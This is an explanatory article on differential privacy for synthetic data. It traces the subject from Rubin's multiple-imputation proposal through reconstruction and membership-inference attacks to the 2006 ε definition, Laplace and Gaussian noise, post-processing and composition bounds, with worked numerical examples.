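# Differential privacy for synthetic data, from the 2006 definition to Rényi and moments accounting

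## Synthetic data before 2006 and why it can leak

Synthetic data are artificial records that a computer program generates to share statistical properties with a real dataset. A synthetic census file has rows that look like people, with ages, incomes and counties, and an analyst can run ordinary regressions on it. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a published result can depend on any one person's record. Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues defined it in 2006, and synthetic data are differentially private when the process that generated them satisfies the definition. The proposal to publish simulated people came thirteen years earlier, and its early proponents relied largely on the simulation itself to protect privacy.

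### Records of people who do not exist

Statistical agencies collect answers under a promise of confidentiality, often a legal one. But researchers want the individual rows, because published tables cover only the questions someone thought to tabulate. In Statistics Canada's *Survey Methodology* (2004), the statistician Jerome Reiter listed the usual compromises. Agencies release ages in five-year bands, report every high income as "$100,000 or more", swap values between respondents or add random noise. All of these spoil some analyses, and users may have to learn unfamiliar methods to analyse the altered file correctly.

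In 1993 Donald Rubin proposed creating synthetic data with multiple imputation, a technique for surveys with gaps. The statistician fills in each missing value several times with plausible draws from a model, and the spread among the draws shows how uncertain they are. Statistics Netherlands' *Task 7. Synthetic data files* describes Rubin's idea as treating everyone the survey had not reached as missing data and filling in their values.

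*Multiple Imputation for Disclosure Limitation* (Reiter, 2009) gives the example of an agency that has surveyed 10,000 people and knows their race, sex, income and whether they have a certain disease. The agency also has a list of the whole population that shows only race and sex. It picks 20,000 people at random from the list and invents an income and a disease status for each, using the distribution it estimated from the survey for people of that race and sex. It does this ten times and publishes ten files. An analyst who wants to relate disease to income runs the same regression on all ten and averages the coefficients. Hardly any of the people in the files took part in the survey, and even for those who did, the published income and disease status are invented.

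In a more modest proposal the same year, Roderick Little suggested keeping the real respondents and replacing only the risky values. The US Federal Reserve Board did this in its Survey of Consumer Finances, where it replaced the dollar amounts most likely to identify someone. When Reiter wrote in 2004, no agency had yet released a file in which every person was simulated. The US Census Bureau moved closer to that in 2007 with a public file on income and benefits in which it had synthesized all but four of more than six hundred variables.

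The drawback is that a synthetic file contains only the relationships its makers put in the model. If the model has no link between education and disease, analysts will not find one in the file, however strong the link is in the population.

Companies have since taken up the idea. In *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation*, Ganev and De Cristofaro (2026) count more than ten well-funded vendors of synthetic data, with customers in insurance, healthcare and online retail. In *How to DP-fy Your Data*, Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain that AI developers want synthetic data because public text is running out and recordings by paid contractors don't represent real use well. Contractors talking to a voice assistant, for example, speak more clearly and guardedly than real customers do. Real requests would be better data, but developers cannot freely use them.

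### Queries, marginals and models

A statistical query is a question about a dataset whose answer is an aggregate, such as an average or a total. The simplest is a counting query, which returns the number of rows that satisfy some condition. A marginal is a table of counts over a few columns, such as age by county. With ten age bands and fifty counties, it has 500 cells, and each cell is the answer to one counting query. The number of marginals grows quickly with the number of columns. A dataset with 15 columns has 105 two-column marginals.

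A generative model is a program that learns an approximation of the probability distribution behind a dataset, then draws new records from that approximation. Reiter's income-and-disease model is a small example. Many current generative models are neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable values called weights.

Training a network means adjusting its weights until its outputs fit the data. Suppose a network has a single weight w and predicts y as w times x, and a record has x = 2 and y = 10. If w is 3, the prediction is 6. The loss measures how bad the prediction is; with squared error it is (6 − 10)² = 16. The gradient is the slope of the loss as the weight changes, here 2 × (6 − 10) × 2 = −16. Because the gradient is negative, raising w lowers the loss, so the training program raises w slightly. With a step size of 0.05, w rises by 0.05 × 16 = 0.8 to 3.8, the prediction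 becomes 7.6 and the loss falls to 5.76.

Real training does this for every weight at once and averages the gradients over a batch, a small random group of records. An epoch is one pass through the whole dataset. With 10,000 records and batches of 100, an epoch takes 100 steps, and fifty epochs take 5,000. Over those fifty epochs, training uses each person's record fifty times, and each time the record's gradient changes the weights a little. In many generative models the loss falls as the model gives more probability to the training records, so the record's gradient pushes the model towards producing rows like that person's.

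### Rebuilding a database from counts

Fully synthetic data can disclose private information if the model that generates it is "too accurate", as Reiter warned in 2009. If everyone in a small demographic group has a disease, a good model will generate data in which every member of the group has it, and anybody who knows that a neighbour belongs to the group learns the neighbour's diagnosis. Stef van Buuren is less cautious in the textbook section *Other applications*, where he credits Rubin's fully synthetic files with "the obvious advantage of zero disclosure risk".

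Dinur and Nissim (2003) had already published a more general result in *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy*. They modelled a database as a string of n secret bits, one per person, say 1 for ill and 0 for healthy. A query counts the 1s in a chosen subset of people, and the database owner may answer with some error. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov, Schutzman and colleagues, 2020) presents a version in which the attacker knows everything about these people except the secret bit, and queries must select people by their characteristics, not by name, as in "how many women over sixty are ill?"

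An example with four people shows the mechanism. Ana, Chloe and Dev are ill and Ben is healthy, which is one of sixteen possible patterns of illness. The data owner adds an error of at most one to every answer, and the attacker knows this.

- The attacker asks how many of the four are ill and receives 4. The true count must then be at least 3, which rules out eleven patterns and leaves five.
- For Ben and Chloe the answer is 0, so at most one of them is ill. Two patterns survive: Ana and Dev are ill in both, along with either Ben or Chloe.
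- For Ana, Ben and Dev the answer is 1, so at most two of them are ill. Ana and Dev already make two, so Ben is healthy and Chloe is the third patient.

Every one of the three answers was wrong, and the attacker has all four bits right.

Other errors would have left several patterns possible in this example, and with so few people the owner could even have chosen errors that mislead the attacker. Dinur and Nissim's theorem covers the worst case, and its bound becomes useful in larger databases. Suppose the attacker asks about every possible subset of the n people, 2ⁿ in all, and each answer is off by less than αn, where α is the error bound as a fraction of n. Any pattern of bits consistent with all the answers is then wrong for at most 4αn people.

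To prove this by contradiction, suppose the guess were wrong for more than 4αn people. Then either more than 2αn ill people appear as healthy in the guess, or more than 2αn healthy people appear as ill. The attacker asked about every subset, including this group, S, where the true and guessed counts differ by more than 2αn. But both counts lie within αn of the published answer, so they can differ by at most 2αn, which is a contradiction. In a database of 1,000 people with errors of up to 50, the attacker therefore recovers at least 800 bits.

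Asking 2ⁿ questions is infeasible even for a hundred people, so Dinur and Nissim also gave an efficient attack that uses a number of random subset counts proportional to n. The attacker uses linear programming, a standard optimization method, to find values between 0 and 1 that fit all the answers, then rounds each value to the nearest bit. If the answers are off by at most E people, the number of wrong bits is at most a constant times E², so the attack needs errors well below √n. For 10,000 people, √n is 100, and errors of about ten people leave on the order of a hundred wrong bits.

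Keeping the errors above √n is not enough because, as Cohen and colleagues warn, "preventing reconstruction attacks does not mean preserving privacy." In their example, the owner picks a random half of the rows, answers every query from that half and doubles the result. The errors are roughly √n, or slightly more if there are many queries, and no attacker can rebuild three quarters of the bits, because half of them played no part in the answers. Yet the answers can expose everything about the people in the chosen half.

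All of this applies to synthetic data because a synthetic table is, in effect, a very large set of answers. Anyone who has the table can count the rows that meet any condition and scale the count up to the size of the real database. If those counts are close to the truth for enough conditions, the attacker has everything the efficient attack requires. The subsets counted do not have to be purely random. Cohen and colleagues point out that marginals over small sets of columns can be enough, such as the number of people with blue eyes, brown hair and a birthday in August. The attack still runs efficiently if only three quarters of the counts are accurate.

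The theorem does not apply to a synthetic file that is far from the truth on most counts, which a crude regression model may produce. Some families of queries are also much safer than others; an owner can answer simple histograms with errors far below √n and still protect everyone. The theorem excludes a synthetic file that is both very accurate for every question and safe for every person. Reconstruction is also a practical threat. In 2018 the US Census Bureau carried out a large reconstruction of its own, which motivated it to adopt differential privacy for the 2020 census.

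### Models that memorize

Neural networks add a second source of leakage, memorization. A network with enough weights can lower its loss by concentrating probability on individual training records. Common records are at little risk because thousands of similar rows shape the same region of the distribution. But the record of a 97-year-old farmer with an income of $410,000 has no similar rows around it, and the model may be able to fit it only by encoding that record. Samples from the model can then include a near-copy of it. Ponomareva and colleagues call the belief that synthetic data are inherently private "a common and dangerous misconception".

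Attackers look for these traces with membership inference, working out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Membership alone can reveal a secret, such as a diagnosis when the training data came from an HIV clinic. *Biologically-Informed Hybrid Membership Inference Attacks on Generative Genomic Models* (2025) traces the use of the method against machine-learning models to Shokri and colleagues in 2017. *Finding Connections* (2026) explains that attackers of synthetic tables look for places where the synthetic rows are unusually dense or nearly duplicate one another. In the simplest version, the attacker measures the distance from the farmer's real record to the closest synthetic row. If that distance is much smaller than it is for comparable people who were certainly not in the training data, the farmer's record was probably in it.

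The method works on current generators. In the 2025 MIDST contest, competitors attacked diffusion models, which generate records by gradually removing noise from random starting values. The Vector Institute's *Privacy Potions for Production* reports more than 700 submitted attacks. The winner among competitors with access to the model's internals found 46% of the members at a false-positive rate of 10%. Given 1,000 members and 1,000 outsiders, this attack would flag 460 members and wrongly flag 100 outsiders. Random guessing at the same false-positive rate would flag 100 of each.

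Many publishers check for copying with simpler tests. A common one measures the distance from each synthetic row to its closest training row. The file passes if the 5th percentile of these distances is no smaller than the same figure for real records that the model never saw. Thirty near-copies of unusual patients among 10,000 rows barely change that percentile, so the file can still pass. *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs* (2026) raises the same objection for synthetic health records, where a good average can hide the memorization of a few patients. According to Ganev and De Cristofaro, half of the leading vendors rely only on similarity tests like this.

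Researchers are not much stricter. In *Position*, Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026) screened the papers accepted in 2024 and 2025 at three major conferences, including ICML and NeurIPS. Among the ICML 2025 papers that used synthetic data, only a small minority backed their privacy language with a formal guarantee or an attack. The exact shares should be read with some caution, because the screening relied on keyword-like rules and compulsory ethics statements inflate the privacy language in NeurIPS papers.

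Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026), in *SoK*, measured how much such releases reveal. They trained generators on 1,000 records from Adult, a standard dataset of US census records. The attacker saw the synthetic table and every column of a person's record except income, and had to guess whether that income was high or low. Always guessing the more common value scores 50, and a perfect attack scores 100. Golob and colleagues ran the attack on people in the training data and then on others from the same population. These are the results for the generators without differential privacy.

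| Generator | People in the training data | Other people | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabDDPM (diffusion model) | 86.4 | 72.9 | 13.5 |
| Synthpop (statistical models, column by column) | 73.7 | 72.1 | 1.6 |
| ARF (random forests) | 65.9 | 63.6 | 2.3 |
| TVAE (neural network) | 63.3 | 63.4 | −0.1 |
| CTGAN (neural network) | 51.2 | 50.7 | 0.5 |

The column for other people shows how much anyone can infer from the general patterns that the synthetic table preserves, and any useful table allows some inference of this kind. Only the gap between training subjects and other people is evidence of memorization. TabDDPM and Synthpop expose outsiders about equally, but TabDDPM exposes its own training subjects far more, and it is the only generator here whose gap is statistically distinguishable from zero. In a separate test on health-survey data, the attack's score against TabDDPM fell from 75.1 with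 1,000 training records to 47.7 with 100,000, which Golob and colleagues attribute to each record having less weight in a larger dataset.

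## 2006: the definition of differential privacy

If a data owner answers every query from a random half of the rows, reconstruction fails but the people in that half are still exposed, so a definition of privacy has to rule out more than reconstruction. Three papers from 2006 developed such a definition. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues stated the condition in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* and showed how to meet it by adding random noise. In *Differential Privacy*, Dwork explained why a more ambitious goal is unattainable. In *Our Data, Ourselves*, Dwork, Kenthapadi and colleagues relaxed the condition slightly, and most private training of neural networks now relies on the relaxed form. The original name was "ε-indistinguishability". Michael Schroeder suggested "differential privacy", as Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017) recall in the journal version of *Calibrating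 Noise to Sensitivity*.

### An impossible goal

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that access to a statistical database should not let anyone learn something about a person that they could not have learned without it. Dwork proved that no useful database can meet this standard, and illustrated the problem with the height of the radio host Terry Gross. Suppose her height is secret, and a database gives the average heights of women of different nationalities. The fact that Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman reveals very little by itself, but someone who knows it can use the database to work out her exact height.

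The general proof replaces the remark about Lithuanian women with an encrypted message. Someone who knows the data publishes a personal secret, encrypted using the database's answers as the key. Only people who can query the database can decrypt it.

The attack works even if Gross is not in the database, so deleting her record would not have protected her. Dwork therefore replaced absolute guarantees with a comparison between the data with a person's record and the same data without it. Any consequence of the published result should be almost as likely in both cases. If an insurer consults the database before deciding whether to cover Gross, including her record should barely change her chance of being covered.

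### The ε definition

A mechanism is a randomized procedure that takes a dataset and produces an output, and two datasets are adjacent if they differ in one person's record. A mechanism M is ε-differentially private if, for all adjacent datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

The left side is the probability that the output falls in S when the data are D. S can be any set of outputs, such as all the synthetic tables that would lead an insurer to refuse Gross. The data are fixed, so the probabilities come only from the random choices inside M. The condition therefore requires no assumptions about where the data came from or what an attacker already knows. The attacker may even know every record except one.

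The parameter ε is zero or more. At ε = 0 the output cannot depend on the data. At ε = 0.1 the factor e^ε is about 1.105, and at ε = 1 it is e, or about 2.72. Suppose the insurer would refuse Gross with probability 10% without her record. With her record and ε = 0.1, the probability is at most 11.05%. The bound also holds with the two datasets swapped, so including her record cannot lower the probability much either.

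A deterministic procedure can meet this condition only if it gives the same output for every dataset. If two datasets give different outputs, then changing one into the other a row at a time must change the output at some step. An attacker who knows that the real dataset is either the one just before or the one just after that step can tell which it is from the output, and so learn the row that differs.

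Survey researchers were already using a procedure that meets the definition. In the 1960s Stanley Warner proposed that people answer embarrassing questions falsely with a known probability. If each respondent tells the truth with probability 75% and gives the opposite answer otherwise, a "yes" is three times as likely from someone whose true answer is yes as from someone whose true answer is no. The procedure is therefore ε-differentially private with e^ε = 3, or ε of about 1.1. Because the analyst knows the rate of false answers, they can correct the total for it.

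The definition limits the ratio of the two probabilities, rather than their difference, because a mechanism can keep the difference tiny and still expose somebody in every run. Suppose a mechanism picks one row at random from a million and publishes it. Changing one person's record changes the probability of any set of outputs by at most one in a million. But Ana's row has probability zero of appearing when she is not in the data, so no finite ε is large enough to bound the ratio.

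### Sensitivity and Laplace noise

The sensitivity of a computation is the most that one person's record can change its value. For a count it is 1. For a sum of incomes it is unlimited unless the owner caps each income. With a cap of $200,000, it is $200,000. When the result is a list of numbers, this version of sensitivity adds up the absolute changes across the list. In the 500-cell table of age by county, each person appears in only one cell, so adding a person changes the list by 1 in total. Earlier analyses had added noise in proportion to the number of cells.

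The founding paper's mechanism computes the true answer f(D) and adds noise from the Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. The density of the noise at y is proportional to exp(−|y|/b), where the scale b is the sensitivity Δ divided by ε.

The proof compares the probability density of publishing a number t when the data are D and when they are D′. The noise must equal t − f(D) in the first case and t − f(D′) in the second, so the first density divided by the second is exp((|t − f(D′)| − |t − f(D)|)/b). By the triangle inequality, the difference between the absolute values is at most |f(D) − f(D′)|, which is at most Δ. The ratio is therefore at most exp(Δ/b) = e^ε for every t, and integrating the densities over any set S gives the definition. The same argument works for a list of numbers with independent noise on each entry.

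Suppose a hospital has 412 patients with diabetes and publishes the count with Laplace noise at ε = 0.5. The noise has scale 1/0.5 = 2 and standard deviation 2√2, about 2.8. It exceeds t times its scale in magnitude with probability e^−t, so the published figure is within 6 of the truth about 95% of the time. If the hospital publishes 415, the noise was 3. Without one of these patients, the true count would be 411 and the noise would have had to be 4. The densities at 3 and 4 are proportional to e^−1.5 and e^−2, so 415 is e^0.5, or about 1.65, times as likely with the patient as without. No published number can give a larger ratio in either direction.

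The noise does not grow with the database, so an error of 6 hardly matters in a count of 412 patients but can hide the true count in a cell of three people. This is a problem for synthetic data about small groups. With 10,000 respondents and the same ε, the corrected total from Warner's method has a standard deviation of about 198, compared with 2.8 for the Laplace mechanism. The Laplace mechanism is more accurate because a trusted owner holds the true answers and adds noise once. Adding noise suits numerical answers, but for choosing among options that are not numbers, McSherry and Talwar introduced the exponential mechanism in 2007.

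### The δ, and why it must be tiny

*Our Data, Ourselves* adds a small allowance to the condition. A mechanism is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

When δ = 0, this is the original condition, now called pure differential privacy. A positive δ allows the ratio to be far above e^ε, or infinite, but only for rare outputs.

How small δ must be depends on the number of people in the table. A mechanism that independently publishes each row in full with probability δ satisfies the definition, even with ε = 0, because one person's record changes the probability of any set of outputs by at most δ. In a table of a million people, this mechanism exposes ten people per run on average at δ = 10⁻⁵, and one at δ = 10⁻⁶, which is one over the number of people. At δ = 10⁻⁹, it exposes somebody about once in a thousand runs. *The Complexity of Differential Privacy*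 (Vadhan, 2017) describes δ as an upper bound on the probability of catastrophic failure, such as publishing the whole dataset.

Vadhan also shows why the relaxed condition has to cover sets of outputs. A mechanism could publish the entire database along with a random number between 1 and 1/δ. Each exact output would then have probability at most δ, so the mechanism would satisfy the condition if it were checked one output at a time, even though it always reveals the whole database.

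### Gaussian noise

Gaussian noise cannot meet the pure condition for any ε. Under Laplace noise, a shift of one unit changes the density by at most a fixed factor. Under Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the densities at x and x + 1 differ by the factor exp((2x + 1)/2σ²), which grows without limit as x grows. With σ = 4, the factor is 1.03 at x = 0, e at x = 15.5 and above 12 at x = 40. Noise above 15.5 occurs about five times in 100,000, and δ allows for such rare cases.

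Setting δ to the probability of those cases would be safe but wasteful, because only the part of the probability that exceeds the e^ε allowance counts. Balle and Wang (2018), in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, derived the exact value:

δ = Φ(Δ/2σ − εσ/Δ) − e^ε × Φ(−Δ/2σ − εσ/Δ).

Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. The first term is the probability of the outputs whose ratio exceeds e^ε, and the second is e^ε times the probability of those outputs under the adjacent dataset. For a count with σ = 4 and ε = 1, the formula gives 5.33 × 10⁻⁵ minus 5.04 × 10⁻⁵, or about 2.9 × 10⁻⁶.

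Nothing forces the choice of ε = 1. The same noise, on the same count, also satisfies the definition with other pairs:

| ε | Smallest δ for σ = 4 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.7 × 10⁻³ |
| 1 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1.5 | 8 × 10⁻¹¹ |

A Gaussian mechanism satisfies all these (ε, δ) pairs at once, along with every pair between them on the curve of its guarantees. A publisher who reports "ε = 1, δ = 2.9 × 10⁻⁶" has given one point on that curve.

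The textbook formula, σ = Δ√(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε, is an approximation that applies to ε below 1. Close to that limit, it gives a σ of about 5.1 where 4 is enough. At large ε it gives too little noise, because its σ shrinks in proportion to 1/ε. Balle and Wang proved that for practical values of δ the noise must stay above Δ/√(2ε), which shrinks more slowly. *Reviewing and Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (2019) lists a dozen papers that applied the classical formulas at values of ε and δ where the noise was too small, so their guarantees did not hold.

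Gaussian noise is worth this trouble when a release contains many numbers. It is scaled to the L2 sensitivity, the square root of the sum of squared changes. For example, a release of all two-column marginals of a 15-column dataset contains 105 tables. Adding a person raises one cell in each table by 1, so the changes sum to 105 but the L2 sensitivity is only √105, about 10.2. At ε = 1, Laplace noise needs a standard deviation of about 148 on each cell, while Gaussian noise with δ of one in a million needs about 43.

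### Post-processing

Post-processing is any further computation on a private output that does not touch the real data again. It costs no privacy. Let M be an (ε, δ)-differentially private mechanism and g the further computation. For any set S of final results, collect in T all the outputs of M that g turns into a member of S. Then g(M(D)) lands in S exactly when M(D) lands in T, and

Pr[g(M(D)) ∈ S] = Pr[M(D) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ T] + δ = e^ε × Pr[g(M(D′)) ∈ S] + δ.

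If g makes its own random choices, the argument holds for each outcome of those choices, and averaging over the outcomes preserves the inequality.

This proof shows that private synthetic data can be reused any number of times without weakening the privacy guarantee. Suppose a hospital trains a generative model with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, and the private mechanism outputs the model's weights. Drawing synthetic patients requires only the weights and fresh random numbers, so it is post-processing, and the guarantee is the same whether the hospital draws a thousand rows or a billion. The hospital can also publish the weights, and users can run any regression on the rows, train other models on them or match them against a voter roll. The same guarantee holds against an attacker who keeps the file and develops a better attack fifty years later.

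Post-processing can also remove some of the error that noise adds. An agency can set negative counts to zero or adjust two noisy tables until their totals agree. Because the distribution of the noise is public, Balle and Wang can use standard statistical estimators to bring noisy answers closer to the truth.

The proof fails if g uses the real data. A publisher who deletes synthetic rows that are too close to real ones is using the real records again. If the finished file has a conspicuous gap around the 97-year-old farmer's values, that is evidence that the farmer was in the training data. Picking the best of ten private models by comparing each with the real records has the same flaw, unless the comparison is also private and its privacy loss is added to the total.

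A private table released once and for all can be reused without limit, but the founding paper proved that every such table fails to answer some low-sensitivity queries usefully, unless the number of people is exponential in the number of bits per record. Whoever makes a synthetic table therefore has to decide which questions it should answer well.

### Groups, adjacency and the unit of privacy

The definition compares datasets that differ in one record, but it also gives small groups weaker protection. Removing a family of four one member at a time takes four steps. Each step changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε, so all four change it by at most e^(4ε). With ε = 0.5, that is a factor of 7.4 for the family, against 1.65 for each member. In the relaxed version, ε becomes kε for a group of k people, and δ grows to at most k × e^((k−1)ε) × δ. Dwork expected the protection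 to disintegrate as groups grow. This is necessary because a useful survey must be able to give different results for cancer patients and healthy teenagers.

Researchers use two versions of adjacency: either one dataset has an extra person, or both have the same size and differ in one person's record. The 2006 paper used the second version, replacement, and the journal version uses the first, adding or removing. Replacing a person in a histogram takes 1 from one cell and adds 1 to another, so the sensitivity is 2, compared with 1 for adding or removing a person. Replacement therefore needs twice as much Laplace noise on the histogram for the same ε. In general, a mechanism that is ε-differentially private for adding or removing is 2ε-differentially private for replacement, because a replacement is a removal followed by an addition. The guarantees of two products advertised with ε = 1 may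 differ by this factor if they use different versions of adjacency.

The choice of what counts as a record can make a larger difference. A hospital table may have one row per visit, and a patient with a chronic illness may have thirty visits. If the hospital protects single visits with ε = 0.2, the guarantee for that patient is ε = 6, which allows the probability of an output to change by a factor of about 400. To protect people, the hospital must define adjacency by person and measure sensitivity over all the rows that one person contributes. That is often impractical with text from the internet. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* that one person's sensitive information may appear in many documents. Developers of language models may instead protect single documents, in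 which case the guarantee covers a document and not the person it describes.

### What ε allows an attacker

Membership inference gives ε a concrete meaning. Let S be all the outputs that make the attacker say yes, Ana's record was in the data. When Ana is in the data, the probability of S is the attack's true positive rate. When she isn't, it is the false positive rate. The definition then says directly that

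true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ.

Dwork and colleagues credit Larry Wasserman and Shuheng Zhou with this reading, in 2010. It holds for every attack, including those nobody has thought of. If an attacker accepts a false positive rate of 1% and δ is negligible, these are the limits:

| ε | Highest possible true positive rate |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4% |
| 3 | 20% |
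| 4 | 55% |
| 8 | 99.97% |

For ε = 8 the formula gives 2,981%, which is above 100% and so sets no limit. The last row comes from applying the same inequality to the attacker's "no" answers. The probability of a "no" when Ana is absent is 99%, and it can be at most e^8 times the probability of a "no" when she is present. The attacker must therefore miss at least 0.03% of members, which is all that ε = 8 guarantees by itself. An ε below about 1.5 would have ruled out the winning MIDST attack, which found 46% of members at a 10% false positive rate.

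These limits are for the worst mechanism that satisfies a given ε, and real mechanisms usually do better. For example, adding Gaussian noise with σ = 0.6 to a count gives ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The attacker sees the noisy count and guesses that Ana's record is included if the count is above a threshold. For a false positive rate of 1%, the threshold must be 2.33 standard deviations above the true count without Ana. Her record moves the centre by 1/0.6 = 1.67 standard deviations, so the attacker detects her with probability 25%. The (8, 10⁻⁵) guarantee alone would permit nearly 100%, but the mechanism also satisfies other (ε, δ) pairs, which limit the attack further.

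Kulynych and colleagues use the whole curve, and extend it from membership to the risks of re-identifying someone, inferring an attribute and reconstructing a record. They assume the attacker knows every record but one and has some prior idea of what the missing record could be. The baseline is the attacker's best chance of success without seeing the output. They prove that the chance after seeing it is at most the highest true positive rate of any membership attack whose false positive rate equals the baseline. So if 1% of people have a disease and ε = 1, an attacker guessing that a particular patient has it can succeed at most 2.7% of the time.

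If the mechanism had run without the target's record, its output would contain nothing about that record, and the attacker could do no better than the baseline. Differential privacy limits how much including the record can raise the probability of any event that depends on the output, such as the attacker guessing right.

For the state-level release of the 2020 US census, with ε = 10.6 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰, attribute inference could improve on the baseline by more than 99 percentage points under a standard calculation. A calculation based on Rényi differential privacy, a definition from 2017, lowers that limit to 73 points, and the new bound lowers it to 52. An improvement of 52 points is still large, but the bound assumes an attacker who knows everyone else's data. Kulynych and colleagues cite experiments in which even an ε above 10 prevented practical reconstruction.

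Tighter bounds let a developer add less noise for the same risk, about 20% less in tests. When the small language model GPT-2 was retrained to judge whether a text is positive or negative, with the attacker's gain capped at 15 percentage points, the tighter bounds raised accuracy from 52%, barely better than chance, to 70%. In this case, the old calculation made private training look useless.

A publisher can make the risk look small by choosing a low baseline. With σ = 0.6, an attacker with a baseline of 50% can reach a 95% chance of success, while one with a baseline of 1 in 10,000 can reach only 2%. The 2% figure sounds reassuring on its own, although the attacker's chance has grown two hundredfold. Kulynych and colleagues warn that setting baselines too low could create "privacy theater".

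### Facts about the population

Differential privacy puts no limit on what people can infer from general patterns. Dwork and colleagues give the example of Alice, whom an attacker knows to be a smoker. A differentially private study shows a strong link between smoking and lung disease, and the attacker concludes that Alice is at high risk. The conclusion may hurt her, for instance if the attacker sells insurance, but studies are meant to find such links, and this one would have found the same link without her data.

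The same holds for synthetic tables. Golob and colleagues found a 13.5-point gap between an attack's scores on TabDDPM's training subjects and on other people, and the attack scored 72.9 on the other people. Private training limits the gap, but not the score on people outside the training data.

Large groups' secrets are exposed for a similar reason. If a factory's workers make up a tenth of the respondents to a health survey, an accurate table will show that they are unusually ill, even though no single worker's record has much effect on it. The definition covers only what the mechanism publishes, so ε does not limit what someone could learn by stealing the raw data, which a trusted owner holds in the 2006 setting. Warner's respondents did not have to trust an owner, because they randomized their answers before handing them over.

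## 2006 to 2015: adding up privacy loss over many releases

The 2006 definition covers a single run of a mechanism, but data owners usually run more than one. Suppose the hospital with 412 diabetes patients answers the same question every day and adds fresh Laplace noise of scale 2 each time. Every answer satisfies the definition with ε = 0.5. After 10,000 days, anyone can average the answers and round to get 412, because the noise in the average has a standard deviation of 0.028.

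Separate pieces of information can also reveal more when combined. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, describes an employer who pays for health benefits and regularly sees how many employees are receiving prenatal care. If the count rises on the day a new employee starts, the employer can guess that she is pregnant.

Composition is the rule for the total privacy loss of several mechanisms that use the same data. It determines whether an iterative method can be private. A network that trains for 5,000 steps computes something new from the real records at every step. If the total loss exceeded any reasonable ε after a few hundred steps, nobody could train the network privately, however little each step revealed.

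### Basic composition

If k mechanisms run independently on the same dataset D, and mechanism i is εᵢ-differentially private, the probability of a particular list of outputs is the product of the probabilities of the individual outputs. The same holds for an adjacent dataset D′, so the ratio between the two probabilities is a product of k ratios. The ith ratio is at most e^εᵢ, so the product is at most e^(ε₁ + … + ε_k). Summing over the lists in any set S shows that the combined release is (ε₁ + … + ε_k)-differentially private.

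If k mechanisms each satisfy ε-differential privacy, together they satisfy kε-differential privacy. If each satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy, together they satisfy (kε, kδ)-differential privacy. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* proved a version for Laplace noise, and *Our Data, Ourselves* stated a more general one.

Publishers can therefore treat ε as a budget. With a total of ε = 1 for 100 counts, each count gets 0.01 and needs Laplace noise of scale 100, which is large relative to the hospital's 412 patients. The hospital could instead assign 0.5 to the diabetes count and divide the rest among the other 99.

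Steinke shows with a worst case that basic composition cannot be improved for pure differential privacy. Suppose the hospital publishes twenty counts, and removing one patient lowers all of them by 1. If all twenty noise values are positive, each published number is e^ε times as likely with the patient as without, and the whole list is e^(20ε) times as likely. This happens with probability 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. Basic composition is exact only because the pure definition must hold even for events this rare.

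### The privacy loss random variable

To use the rarity of bad outcomes, one needs to know how often each ratio occurs. Fix two adjacent datasets D and D′, run the mechanism on D and call the output y. The privacy loss is

L = ln(Pr[M(D) = y] / Pr[M(D′) = y]),

with densities in place of probabilities for continuous outputs. Because y is random, L is a random variable. A positive L is evidence for the true dataset D, and a negative L points the attacker towards the wrong one. In Warner's survey, where respondents tell the truth 75% of the time, L is ln 3 (about 1.1) with probability 75% and −1.1 with probability 25%. Its average is 0.55, half its maximum.

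The logarithm turns the product of ratios into a sum, so the privacy losses of independent mechanisms add up. Pure ε-differential privacy requires that the loss L never exceed ε, while (ε, δ)-differential privacy holds if L exceeds ε with probability at most δ. The exact δ is smaller than the probability that L exceeds ε, and equals the average of max(0, 1 − e^(ε − L)). An output whose loss is barely above ε adds almost nothing to this average, while an output with infinite loss adds its full probability.

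### Advanced composition

Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan (2010) needed a better rule for adding up privacy loss because their algorithm in *Boosting and Differential Privacy* builds a private summary of a database in many small steps. They proved that the total loss over k steps, each with privacy loss ε, grows much more slowly than kε if the publisher accepts a small δ.

The proof first bounds the average loss of one ε-differentially private step. If p(y) and q(y) are the probabilities of output y under the two datasets, the average loss is the sum of p ln(p/q) over all outputs. The average loss in the opposite direction, the sum of q ln(q/p), is never negative, so adding it gives an upper bound, the sum of (p − q) ln(p/q). The logarithm is at most ε in size, and p and q differ by at most e^ε − 1 times the smaller of them. The smaller values add up to at most 1, so the average loss is at most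 ε(e^ε − 1), or about ε² when ε is small. Steinke gives a sharper bound of ε²/2.

With ε = 0.01, people following Warner's procedure tell the truth 50.25% of the time. The privacy loss is +0.01 in those cases and −0.01 in the rest, so it averages 0.00005. Over many releases, the positive and negative losses nearly cancel, and the total behaves like a random walk with a slight upward drift. After 10,000 releases, the expected total is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 1. The total reaches 100, the bound from basic composition, only if every loss is +0.01.

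Azuma's inequality, a standard result about sums of bounded random steps, makes this precise. If each step lies between −ε and ε, the probability that the total exceeds its expected value by more than tε√k is at most e^(−t²/2). Setting this probability to δ′ gives t = √(2 ln(1/δ′)). Adding the largest possible expected value gives the theorem:

ε′ = √(2k ln(1/δ′)) × ε + kε(e^ε − 1).

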